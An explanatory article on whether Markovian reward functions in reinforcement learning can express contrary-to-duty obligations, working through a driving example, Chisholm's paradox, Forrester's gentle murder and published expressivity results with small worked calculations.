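# Can Markovian rewards express obligations that arise after a norm is violated?

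## Rewards, norms and what it means for one to express the other

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies only when someone has broken another duty. Agata Ciabattoni and Emery Neufeld of TU Wien give an example from traffic rules in AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025). A driver must always keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to open up more space ahead.

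Both rules are norms, which specify what someone must, may or must not do. A norm describes ideal behaviour, and it is violated when actual behaviour falls short. The 10-metre rule is the primary obligation, and the rule about slowing down is the contrary-to-duty obligation, since it applies only once the gap behind has shrunk below 10 metres. The driver must then slow down even if the gap shrank through no fault of their own, for example because the other car crept up.

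Duties of this kind are common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists several: a guilty man ought to confess, someone who has hurt a friend owes her an apology, and a borrower who returns library books late must pay a fine. People sometimes neglect their primary duties, and what they do next still matters. Since the 1960s, logicians have struggled to express such duties without contradiction in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Computer scientists have run into a related problem with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and learns behaviour that collects a high total. If the agent has only the reward to learn from, the reward must express the duty.

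### Rewards and values

The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. Those probabilities depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A reward function adds a number for each state and action. The reward is Markovian if it, too, depends only on the current state and action. (Some papers let it depend on the next state as well. For the value of a policy this makes no difference, since one can average over the next states.)

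A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, including states it may never reach. To compare policies one needs a single number for each, and the standard choice is a discounted sum: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts only $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the expected total,

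$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

A toy version of the driving example has two states. In "clear", the car behind is at least 10 metres away, and in "tight", it is closer. The driver can hold speed, which earns 1 for progress along the road, or slow down, which earns 0. If the driver slows in the tight state, the car behind uses the extra room ahead to overtake, and the state returns to "clear".

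| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | hold speed | 1 | clear |
| clear | slow down | 0 | tight |
| tight | hold speed | 1 | tight |
| tight | slow down | 0 | clear |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the steady policy, which always holds speed, collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ from either state. The yielding policy holds speed when the road is clear and slows when it is tight. Its value is also 10 from the clear state, but $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ from the tight state. So under a reward for progress alone, it is best to ignore the duty to slow down.

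Subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever the driver holds speed in the tight state lowers the steady policy's value from there to $0.5/(1 - 0.9) = 5$, while the yielding policy still gets 9. Any penalty $p$ above 0.1 is enough, because holding speed once more and then slowing is worth $1 - p + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1 - p$, compared with 9 for slowing immediately. The penalised reward depends only on the current state and action, so it is Markovian, and it gets the driver to do the right thing after the violation.

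### "Markovian" depends on what the state records

That worked because the toy model has a state called "tight". Suppose instead that a driver who came within 10 metres of another car at any time during the trip must report it on arrival. The state on arrival records only the present gap, so a driver who had a near miss and a driver who did not are in the same state. A Markovian reward for filing a report therefore has to be the same for both.

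A non-Markovian reward depends on the history so far, so it can differ even when the current state and action are the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) defines a reward generally as a function of the whole sequence of past states and actions, which covers both Markovian and non-Markovian rewards. Its example of a task that needs a non-Markovian reward is a list of office errands that the agent has to do in a set order.

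Another solution is to add one bit to the state that records whether a near miss has occurred on this trip. The reward for filing a report is then Markovian again. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) turn this into a convention that the state includes anything the agent should have remembered.

If the state is enlarged to include the entire history, every reward is Markovian and the question becomes empty. But then no state ever recurs, and the agent cannot use what it learned in one situation when it meets a similar one. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give a related reason for studying Markovian rewards, which is that rewards over histories get harder to learn from as the history gets longer. Standard algorithms are also designed for Markovian rewards. One therefore has to fix the set of states before asking whether a reward can express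 a duty, and "no Markovian reward can express this duty" always means "no Markovian reward over these states can". Reward machines, small automata that give the reward a finite memory, are a disciplined way to enlarge the state by only as much as a duty needs.

### Three senses of "express"

A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every reward in the driving example doubles the values but doesn't change how the policies rank. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language and argue that the meaning of rewards lies in the preferences over behaviour that they induce. This view doesn't settle which preferences to look at, and for norms there are at least three candidates.

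In one sense, a reward expresses the norms whenever its optimal policy does what they require in every state. The Vienna researchers use this sense. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) defines an optimal policy as one whose value is the highest available from every state. The driving reward with its penalty of 0.5 meets this criterion. In the clear state, holding speed is worth 10 and slowing is worth only $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. In the tight state, slowing is worth 9 and holding speed for one more step is worth $0.5 + 8.1 = 8.6$.

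A stricter demand is that the reward should always give better policies a higher value than worse ones. Abel and colleagues argue for something like this with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task specifies only the optimal policy, walking straight into the fire and standing still at the start are equally wrong, though most people would want to tell them apart. They also consider an intermediate version, in which the designer sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable and requires only that every acceptable policy have a higher value than every unacceptable one. This suits norms fairly well, because norms usually leave many ways to comply. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) adds a practical reason for ranking all policies. Training often stops short of the optimal policy,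 and a reward that ranks them all correctly is then more likely to push the agent in a useful direction.

Ranking policies requires a single value for each, and Abel and colleagues use the policy's value from the start state. By this measure, the driving reward cannot separate the steady policy from the yielding policy when the trip starts in the clear state. Both hold speed there, the road stays clear forever, and both have a value of 10. Only the yielding policy would slow down in the tight state, as the duty requires, but neither policy ever reaches that state, so the penalty makes no difference, however large it is. Abel and colleagues give a two-state example with the same structure. Subramani and colleagues show that the problem is not limited to Markovian rewards, because even a very general way of combining many reward functions cannot separate policies that differ only in states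 neither of them visits.

A little uncertainty removes the tie. Suppose that while the driver holds speed on a clear road, there is a 10 per cent chance at each step that the car behind closes in. From the clear state, the yielding policy is now worth about 9.17 and the steady policy about 7.63. The norms and the reward are the same as before, and only the likelihood of the tight state has changed. Whether that should matter to the question is open to dispute. A tie between policies that behave identically will probably not bother someone who wants the agent to behave well in practice, but it will matter a good deal to someone who thinks of a norm as covering every situation.

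Finally, one can rank histories, the sequences of states and actions that occur. Abel and colleagues rank histories of a fixed length by their discounted total reward. Consistency with the norms can fail here, as in a three-step trip that begins in the tight state on the earlier deterministic road with the penalty of 0.5. A driver who holds speed, then slows, then holds speed again breaks the duty to slow down only in the first step and collects $0.5 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.31$. A driver who never slows breaks it in all three steps and collects $0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355$. The worse history gets the higher total, even though the optimal policy for this same reward obeys both norms in every state, because the trip ends before the gain from slowing down can make up for the reward lost by slowing.

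A penalty of 1 would put these two histories in the right order (0.81 against 0). But whatever the size of the penalty, discounting can rank a history with more violations above one with fewer. If the reward is $-1$ for each violation and 0 otherwise, one violation now lowers the return by 1, while two violations seven and eight steps from now lower it by only $0.48 + 0.43 = 0.91$. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) accordingly states its guarantee in terms of the discounted count of violations: where the norms do not conflict, its best policies minimise that count.

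So the same reward can succeed in one sense and fail in the other two. Impossibility results and working systems often rely on different senses. Abel and colleagues proved that no Markovian reward can express some sets of acceptable policies, some rankings of policies and some rankings of histories. Their theorem is consistent with a Vienna experiment in which the optimal policy complies with a particular set of norms.

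### Writing the duties down

Deontic logicians write a conditional obligation as O(p|q), meaning that p is obligatory when q is true. An unconditional duty is written O(p|⊤), where ⊤ is always true. If we ignore the car in front and let *gap* mean that the car behind is at least 10 metres away and *slow* that the driver is slowing down, the driving norms are O(*gap*|⊤) and O(*slow*|¬*gap*), where ¬ means "not". The second norm applies when the first is violated. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the same pattern, O(a|⊤) together with O(b|¬a), as its model case of a contrary-to-duty obligation.

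*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) defines when such a norm is violated. A state violates O(p|q) if q is true there and p is not, and a history complies if it contains no violating state. To apply this to an MDP, the paper labels each state with the statements that are true in it. State labels alone cannot record slowing down, because it is an action. The paper notes the same problem with the duty to stop at a red light, and later papers by the same group let the labels cover actions too.

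Norms often involve time as well, as deadlines do. For these, researchers use linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for describing histories. It adds four operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- Next, written X: X *slow* is true if the driver slows at the next step.
- Until, written U: *slow* U *gap* is true if the driver slows at every step until the 10 metres are restored, and they are in fact restored at some point.
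- Eventually, written F: F *gap* is true if the car behind is at least 10 metres away now or at some later step.
- Always, written G: G *gap* is true if it is at least 10 metres away now and at every later step.

Many papers write ○, ◇ and □ for next, eventually and always. Only "next" and "until" are necessary, since F p is equivalent to ⊤ U p, and G p means that ¬p never happens. LTL deals with infinite histories, while its variant LTLf deals with finite ones and so suits tasks that end.

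The formula G *gap* means that the driver always keeps a distance of 10 metres, not that the driver ought to. Neufeld and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that no LTL formula can express an obligation. Suppose some formula meant O(p|q) and were true of exactly the histories that comply with that obligation. Its negation would then mean that p is not obligatory when q holds, which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every history complies with it. A history that complies with the obligation would therefore make both the formula and its negation true, which is impossible.

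LTL can still describe which histories comply. For O(p|q), the compliance specification is G(q → p), which requires p at every step where q holds. The violation specification, F(q ∧ ¬p), becomes true once q has held without p at some step. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) attaches its penalties to violation specifications.

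Whether each norm has its own formula matters greatly for a contrary-to-duty obligation. Joining the two driving norms into one compliance specification gives G *gap* ∧ G(¬*gap* → *slow*). If the driver always keeps 10 metres, the second part is automatically true. If the gap falls below 10 metres even once, the whole formula is false, whether or not the driver then slows down. An agent that cares only about satisfying the joint formula therefore has no reason to slow down once the duty to do so begins. If each norm has its own formula and penalty, the agent still has a reason to slow down after the gap is violated.

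### What makes a duty hard to reward

The driving example is an easy case in three respects, and each can fail separately.

When a driver follows another car too closely, the violation is visible in the current state, so the driver or a sensor can detect from the gap that the duty to slow down applies. The duty to report a near miss on arrival depends on a past violation, which the current state may not record.

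The driver's obligation in the tight state also does not depend on what she chooses in any other state. A duty to phone ahead if and only if one is going to visit is different, because whether the call is right depends on the later choice of whether to visit. A Markovian reward for the call cannot depend on that choice unless the state already records it.

The driving norms concern what happens, so anyone with a full record of the trip can check whether the driver kept her distance and slowed down. Other duties depend on how likely an outcome is. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), one agent has a duty to ensure it reaches a checkpoint with a probability of at least 0.7. A single history shows whether the agent got there, but not how likely it was to, so an agent that reaches the checkpoint by luck may still have broken the duty.

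## Chisholm's neighbours: a duty that depends on another choice

The duty to phone ahead if and only if one is going to visit comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Its main character, Jones, has neighbours who need help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out the puzzle in four sentences, which in slightly plainer words are:

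1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

Sentence 1 is the primary obligation and sentence 3 is the contrary-to-duty obligation. All four sentences can be true together, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, use these two observations to test any translation of the story into logic. The translated sentences must be consistent, and none may imply another. Every translation into the system that most logicians tried first fails one test or the other.

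### The contradiction in standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds to ordinary propositional logic a single operator, O, read as "it ought to be that". On the usual interpretation, some possible worlds are ideal, and Op is true when p is true in all the ideal ones. O behaves much like "necessarily", except that Op can be true when p is false, because people can fail to do what is obligatory. McNamara, in *Deontic Logic*, describes an early system from 1926 in which "p ought to be the case" was provably equivalent to "p is the case", so no obligation could be violated.

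Three principles of the standard system matter here:

- K: if O(p → q), then Op → Oq.
- D: if Op, then not O¬p. Duties never conflict.
- NEC: if p is a logical truth, then Op.

Here *g* means "Jones goes" and *t* means "Jones tells them". The arrow is the material conditional of propositional logic, which is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. The most natural translation of the four sentences leads to a contradiction in a few lines.

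| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*g* | sentence 1 |
| 2 | O(*g* → *t*) | sentence 2 |
| 3 | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | sentence 3 |
| 4 | ¬*g* | sentence 4 |
| 5 | O*g* → O*t* | line 2 and K |
| 6 | O*t* | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬*t* | lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O¬*t* | line 6 and D, contradicting line 7 |

Perhaps the translation is at fault. Sentences 2 and 3 are both conditionals, and in each the O can cover the whole conditional or only its second half. That leaves three other combinations.

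| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(*g* → *t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | contradiction |
| O(*g* → *t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| *g* → O*t* | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| *g* → O*t* | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | both of these implications hold |

The implications arise because a material conditional is true whenever its first half is false. Since Jones does not go, *g* → O*t* is true, but so is "if Jones goes, he ought to burn their house down". And since Jones goes in every ideal world, both ¬*g* → ¬*t* and ¬*g* → *t* are true in all of them. The translation therefore makes it just as obligatory that, if Jones stays home, he tells the neighbours he is coming. These versions are consistent only because the conditionals no longer mean much.

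One could also give up D and let the two duties about telling stand side by side. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that no such conflict seems to follow from the story, and that in any system with K and NEC, a single pair O*t* and O¬*t* makes everything obligatory. Another problem is that O*g* and O¬*t* together imply O(*g* ∧ ¬*t*), so Jones ought to go without telling anyone. In the encyclopedia's example, where someone breaks a promise and owes an apology, the same inference yields a duty to keep the promise and apologise for breaking it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity.

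### Conditional obligation as a primitive

The derivation gets from a conditional duty to an unconditional one in two ways. Lines 5 and 6 use deontic detachment, which starts from what Jones ought to do. He ought to go, and if he goes he ought to tell, so he ought to tell. Line 7 uses factual detachment, which starts from what Jones actually does. He stays home, and if he stays home he ought not to tell, so he ought not to tell. Each kind of detachment is plausible alone, but Loewer and Belzer point out that no consistent extension of the standard system can contain both.

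The most popular reply treats conditional obligation as a basic notion that cannot be built from O and the arrow. The story becomes O(*g*|⊤), O(*t*|*g*), O(¬*t*|¬*g*) and ¬*g*. In the logics proposed for this operator, the four formulas are consistent and independent. Logicians still disagree about which kind of detachment to allow.

David Lewis's systems, in which O(p|q) means roughly that p holds in the best worlds where q holds, allow only deontic detachment. Loewer and Belzer object that such a logic describes ideals and cannot derive from them what anyone should actually do, since the actual world may be far from ideal. Azizah al-Hibri's system allows only factual detachment. Loewer and Belzer object to that too, using a version of the story in which Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother, and ought to call ahead if she buys it. She doesn't buy it. In al-Hibri's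 system, it follows that she ought not to call, and it is never true that she ought to, even while she could still have bought the ticket.

Another approach keeps the one-place O but replaces the arrow with a stronger conditional, as in "if Jones were to stay home, he ought not to tell". Mott (1973), in *On Chisholm's paradox*, takes the puzzle to show that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can "get to" from here, not on a perfect world. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the pragmatic oddity returns under this translation, because one can still derive O¬*t* from Jones's staying home and combine it with O*g*.

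### Duties that change with time

The phrase "get to" suggests that timing matters. In the early 1980s Richmond Thomason, Lennart Åqvist and Jaap Hoepelman, Job van Eck, and Loewer and Belzer worked out logics in which obligations hold at particular times. Van Eck described the difficulty as a dilemma. Detachment must be possible, because nobody can take a conditional duty seriously if it never leads to an unconditional one, but it must also be impossible, because otherwise consistent stories become contradictory. The time-indexed reply allows detachment only once the condition can no longer change.

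Loewer and Belzer's version ranks possible histories, which branch as events unfold, from best to worst. At each moment, a person ought to bring about one of the best histories still open. More exactly, let $F(h,t)$ be the set of histories that agree with $h$ up to time $t$ and that no other such history outranks. Then $O_t p$ is true in $h$ if $p$ is true in every member of $F(h,t)$.

While Arabella can still buy the ticket, the best open history is one in which she buys it and calls, so at that time she ought to call. Once she has missed her chance, the best open history is one in which she doesn't call, so from then on she ought not to. The two duties don't contradict each other, because D rules out only conflicts at a single moment. Both kinds of detachment survive, provided that no other relevant fact bears on the duty. (If her grandmother has fallen ill, for instance, that may change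 what she ought to do.)

Strangely, under this rule anything that can no longer change counts as obligatory, because it is true in every open history. Once Arabella has missed her chance to buy the ticket, it ought to be the case that she did not buy it. Loewer and Belzer accept this for an "ought" that guides deliberation, since there is no point in deliberating about the past. For blame, they define a second operator that picks out the histories that were best some number of moments ago.

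The time-indexed reply fails when all the duties concern the same moment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on one by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. Cottage regulations say that there ought to be no dog, that if there is no dog there ought to be no warning sign, and that if there is a dog there ought to be a sign. There is a dog. Adding the same time index to every formula changes nothing, so the logic still yields both a duty to have a sign and a duty not to have one.

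Jones is also a difficult case. Arabella settles whether she is going before it is time to call, but Jones would naturally tell his neighbours before he sets out. When he has to speak or keep quiet, he can still go. The best open history is therefore one in which he tells them and goes, so he ought to tell them, even if he will stay home. By the time it is too late to go, the neighbours already have the message. A defender of the theory can say that this is correct, because Jones ought to tell them *and* go, but sentence 3 still never gives him a duty that he could act on.

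Later work has not settled the matter. Van der Torre and Tan (1998), in *The Temporal Analysis of Chisholm's Paradox*, extended the time-indexed approach with a logic that combines time and preferences. Won argues in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* that theories which rank worlds, long thought immune, face a new puzzle about the same duties. Saint-Croix and Thomason argue in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* that there is no single solution because the paradox contains several separate problems, including how the meaning of an unconditional "ought" shifts with context.

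In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) write norms in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy every constraint. An obligation becomes a constraint on acceptable worlds, and the program drops the constraint if someone violates the obligation. For Jones's three norms, the solver finds two acceptable worlds, one where he goes to help his neighbours and tells them he is coming, and one where he does neither. Adding the fact that he stays home leaves only the second. The same method handles the example of the dog and the sign.

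But dropping the constraint treats Jones's duty to go as if it lapsed when he stayed home, when in fact he violated it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this distinction to object to a related approach, in which one norm defeats another. The encoding also treats the two worlds as equally acceptable, although Jones plainly ought to be in the first. A Markovian reward has trouble even with the weaker demand that Jones should tell his neighbours he is coming if and only if he goes.

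### A two-step decision

Suppose Jones is a reinforcement learner with two choices to make. In state $s_0$ he tells the neighbours that he is coming or he stays silent. Either way he arrives in the same state $s_1$, where he goes or stays home, and then the episode ends. With a Markovian reward $R$ and discount factor $\gamma$, each of the four possible histories has the total

$$G(a_0, a_1) = R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1).$$

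"If you go, tell" means that telling and going should score higher than going in silence:

$$R(s_0, \text{tell}) + \gamma R(s_1, \text{go}) > R(s_0, \text{silent}) + \gamma R(s_1, \text{go}).$$

The second term is the same on both sides. Cancelling it leaves $R(s_0, \text{tell}) > R(s_0, \text{silent})$.

"If you stay, be silent" means that staying home in silence should score higher than announcing a visit and staying home:

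$$R(s_0, \text{silent}) + \gamma R(s_1, \text{stay}) > R(s_0, \text{tell}) + \gamma R(s_1, \text{stay}).$$

Here the cancellation leaves $R(s_0, \text{silent}) > R(s_0, \text{tell})$. No numbers satisfy both inequalities, so no Markovian reward over these two states ranks the histories correctly.

Changing the discount factor doesn't help, since the discounted term cancels whatever $\gamma$ is. Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't help either, because telling and silence lead to the same one. Another way to see the problem is that every Markovian reward satisfies

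$$G(\text{tell, go}) + G(\text{silent, stay}) = G(\text{tell, stay}) + G(\text{silent, go}).$$

The combined return of the two histories in which the message matches the deed always equals that of the two in which it doesn't, so the matching histories can't both be better than both of the others.

This resembles the logical contradiction, which arose when a verdict on telling no longer depended on whether Jones goes. In the MDP, the reward for telling never depends on whether he goes, because he has not yet made that choice and $s_1$ does not record what he said.

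### One remembered bit

We can split $s_1$ into two states, one where Jones has told the neighbours and one where he has kept silent. Every reward in $s_0$ is 0. In the second step, Jones loses 2 if he stays home. He also loses 1 if he stays home after telling the neighbours or goes after keeping silent. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the totals are as follows.

| History | Duties that Jones breaks | Second reward | Discounted total |
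|---|---|---|---|
| tell, go | none | 0 | 0 |
| silent, go | tell if you go | −1 | −0.9 |
| silent, stay | go | −2 | −1.8 |
| tell, stay | go; be silent if you stay | −3 | −2.7 |

Both inequalities now hold, and the history in which Jones does everything right ranks first. The matching histories sum to −1.8 and the mismatched ones to −3.6, a difference that was impossible before the split. The reward is still Markovian, but over three decision states instead of two.

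The extra bit is unnecessary if the only aim is to make Jones behave well. Over the original two states, suppose the reward is 1 for telling, 1 for going and 0 otherwise. Telling and going then earns 1.9, more than any other history, so the optimal policy satisfies all three norms. The reward therefore expresses Chisholm's norms in the first of the three senses of "express", which concerns optimal policies. It fails only further down the ranking, where announcing a visit and staying home earns 1, while staying home in silence earns 0. Each of the four policies produces a different history, so ranking the policies by their value from the start makes the same mistake.

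The mistake matters when Jones can't be sure of going. Suppose that he sets out but, with probability $p$, is stopped and ends up at home. Under the reward with the remembered bit, telling is worth $0.9 \times (-3p)$ and silence is worth $0.9 \times (-1-p)$, so telling is better exactly when $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.2$ the values are −0.54 for telling and −1.08 for silence. At $p = 0.8$ they are −2.16 and −1.62, so Jones does better to say nothing. Without the bit, the difference between the two is $R(s_0, \text{tell}) - R(s_0, \text{silent})$, whatever $p$ is. A designer who knows $p$ can give this difference the right sign, but no single choice is right for values of $p$ both below and above one half.

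Abel and colleagues prove a similar result about using one reward in several environments. Their two environments have the same states and actions, but an action that keeps the agent in place in one moves it in the other. A reward can express a certain set of acceptable policies in each environment, but no single reward on states can do so in both. The reward's designer therefore has to know which environment the agent will be in.

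The order of the choices also matters. If Jones first commits himself to going or staying, and the state records which, a Markovian reward for the message can depend on that commitment, as in Arabella's case and that of the driver whose state shows that the gap has closed. The dog and the warning sign are easier still, because a cottage owner who decides about both at once has four joint actions in one state. A reward can assign 0 to no dog and no sign, −1 to a sign alone, −2 to a dog with a sign and −3 to a dog without one. A Markovian reward can therefore handle this example, although the time-indexed logics cannot. Jones's case is a problem for a Markovian reward because his two choices come at different steps and the state does not record the first.

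### A theorem and a test

The Jones model is the main counterexample in Abel and colleagues' paper with the actions renamed. Their example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. They compare it to the logical function "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. For each of the three task types they consider, the example provides a task that no Markovian reward can express. The first is the set of acceptable policies. The second is the same set treated as a ranking of policies with two levels. The third is a ranking of the corresponding histories of length two.

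Abel and colleagues show that no Markovian reward can express the either-or task, whatever the transition probabilities between the two states and whatever the discount factor. This follows from a standard fact about MDPs. Any policy that is not optimal can be improved, or at least made no worse in any state, by changing its action in a single state, and a series of such changes leads to an optimal policy. Changing one action in either acceptable policy, (tell, go) or (silent, stay), gives (tell, stay) or (silent, go), which are both unacceptable. So if either acceptable policy is not optimal, some unacceptable policy is at least as good. If both are optimal, then both actions in each state are optimal, so the unacceptable policies are optimal too.

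Jones reaches both of his states under every policy, unlike the steady and yielding drivers, whose policies tied because they differed only in a state that neither driver reached. Abel and colleagues add that the either-or task remains inexpressible even if acceptable policies have to be better in every state, not just at the start.

For any particular task, one can calculate whether a suitable reward exists. Each policy $\pi$ has a list of discounted visits, $\rho_\pi$, with one number for each action in each state. That number is the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action at step $t$, multiplied by $\gamma^t$ so that later visits count for less, and summed over all steps.

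The value of the policy from the start is the sum of these numbers multiplied by the corresponding rewards, or $R \cdot \rho_\pi$. Since this is linear in the rewards, a linear program, which is a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can search for them. For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues' algorithm works like this:

1. Find the "fringe", meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
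2. Compute the discounted visits for every acceptable policy and every policy on the fringe.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to have a value lower by at least $\varepsilon$.
4. Make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If it is positive, output the rewards. If not, no Markovian reward expresses the task.

Checking the fringe is enough because of the same fact about single changes. An unacceptable policy beyond the fringe can be improved one change at a time until it becomes optimal, and it must pass through the fringe on the way.

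With $\gamma = 0.9$ again, the acceptable policies for Jones have the visit lists (1, 0, 0.9, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0.9), in the order tell, silent, go, stay. The fringe consists of the mismatched policies, with lists (1, 0, 0, 0.9) and (0, 1, 0.9, 0). Both pairs of lists add up to (1, 1, 0.9, 0.9), so if each acceptable policy has value $v$, the values of the two fringe policies add up to $2v$. Step 3 requires this total to be at most $2v - 2\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ can't be positive, and the algorithm reports that there is no reward. If only (tell, go) is acceptable, a reward of 1 for telling and 1 for going passes the test with $\varepsilon = 0.9$.

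Step 3 is stricter than necessary if acceptable policies only need to have higher values than unacceptable ones. Suppose that only announcing a visit and then staying home is forbidden. A reward of 1 for silence and 1 for going gives the forbidden policy a value of 0 and the three acceptable policies values of 0.9, 1 and 1.9. But if the acceptable policies all had to have the same value, the forbidden policy would have that value too, by the sum rule above. Abel and colleagues prove the same point with a two-state example, and they treat the equal-value version as standard because it fits directly into their account of rankings.

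The test runs in time polynomial in the length of the task description, but that description is a list of policies, which can be very long for a norm. An environment with 20 states and two actions has over a million policies, and an ordinary norm may allow a large share of them. The polynomial-time result also requires that rewards can take any numerical value. When Abel and colleagues restrict rewards to finitely many values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for it is known.

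When a reward exists, the program produces it, and that reward can work well in training. The researchers tested this on the grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35 per cent of the time. They chose two very cautious policies as acceptable, designed a reward for them, and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, for 250 episodes of ten steps, repeating the experiment 50 times. The agent quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent ended up slightly off the acceptable policies, because that reward makes somewhat different behaviour optimal.

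### How often a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also estimated how common inexpressible tasks are. Their standard environment had four states and three actions, which makes 81 possible policies, with a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions. For each data point they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, normally two per set, and ran the linear program on each set. They then varied, one at a time, the number of actions, the number of states, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differ from one another.

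In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the sets grew larger and especially as the acceptable policies became less alike. It was higher when acceptable policies could differ in value. The researchers warn that these trends may depend on the environments they used.

The Jones model has four policies, so there are 15 non-empty sets of acceptable policies. If acceptable policies must all have the same value, a Markovian reward can express nine of these sets: the four single policies, the four pairs that share a message or a deed, and, trivially, all four policies together. If acceptable policies may differ in value, it can also express the four sets of three, for a total of 13. It cannot express the two pairs that share neither a message nor a deed. In one of these pairs the message always matches the deed, and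 in the other it never does.

Random sets are a poor guide to norms, however, because norms have structure. Many norms permit a fixed set of actions in each state, whatever the agent does in other states. A Markovian reward can easily express such a norm by giving 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. Every compliant policy then has a value of 0, and every policy that ever reaches a violation has a lower value. The penalty for holding speed in the tight state worked this way.

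Chisholm's second and third sentences don't fit into such a list, because telling is right in one compliant policy and wrong in the other, and so is going. Abel and colleagues describe another task with this feature, in which an agent must always move in the same direction on a grid. Any direction can be right in any cell, but on a three-by-three grid only 4 of the 262,144 policies comply, and no Markovian reward over the cells can give just those four the highest value. As with Jones, adding a small memory to the state solves the problem. If the state also records the direction of the first move, the reward can penalise every later move in a different direction.

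## The gentle murder: duties in situations a compliant agent never reaches

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published a puzzle with only one conditional duty. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently, and Smith does kill Jones. Many everyday norms have the same form. Claßen and Delgrande give a household example in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, where a robot should leave a precious old vase alone but should handle it gently if moving it is unavoidable.

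### From "gently" to "kill"

In standard deontic logic, Forrester's three sentences imply that Smith ought to kill Jones. Here *k* means "Smith kills Jones" and *g* means "Smith kills Jones gently".

| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O¬*k* | Smith ought not to kill |
| 2 | *k* → O*g* | if he kills, he ought to kill gently |
| 3 | *k* | he kills |
| 4 | O*g* | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | *g* → *k* | killing gently is killing |
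| 6 | O*k* | lines 4 and 5, with NEC and K |
| 7 | ¬O¬*k* | line 6 and D, contradicting line 1 |

Chisholm's contradiction needed two conditional duties and both kinds of detachment. This one needs a single conditional duty, factual detachment, and the step from line 4 to line 6. Logicians call that step weakening, the rule that if an act is obligatory, so is everything it logically implies.

*The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023) goes through Forrester's own version line by line. That version starts from O(*k* → *g*) and uses an extra principle to get to line 2. Dropping that principle avoids the contradiction but leaves the norm about gentleness empty, because Smith kills nobody in the ideal worlds, so O¬*k* implies both O(*k* → *g*) and O(*k* → ¬*g*).

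A well-known reply concerns the scope of the "ought". On Donald Davidson's account of adverbs, "Smith kills Jones gently" means that there is an event that is a killing of Jones by Smith and is gentle. Sinnott-Armstrong (1985), in *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder*, used this account to separate two readings of line 4. On the first, there ought to be an event that is a killing and is gentle. On the second, there is a killing, and *it* ought to be gentle. The second reading captures what the norm requires without implying that there ought to be a killing.

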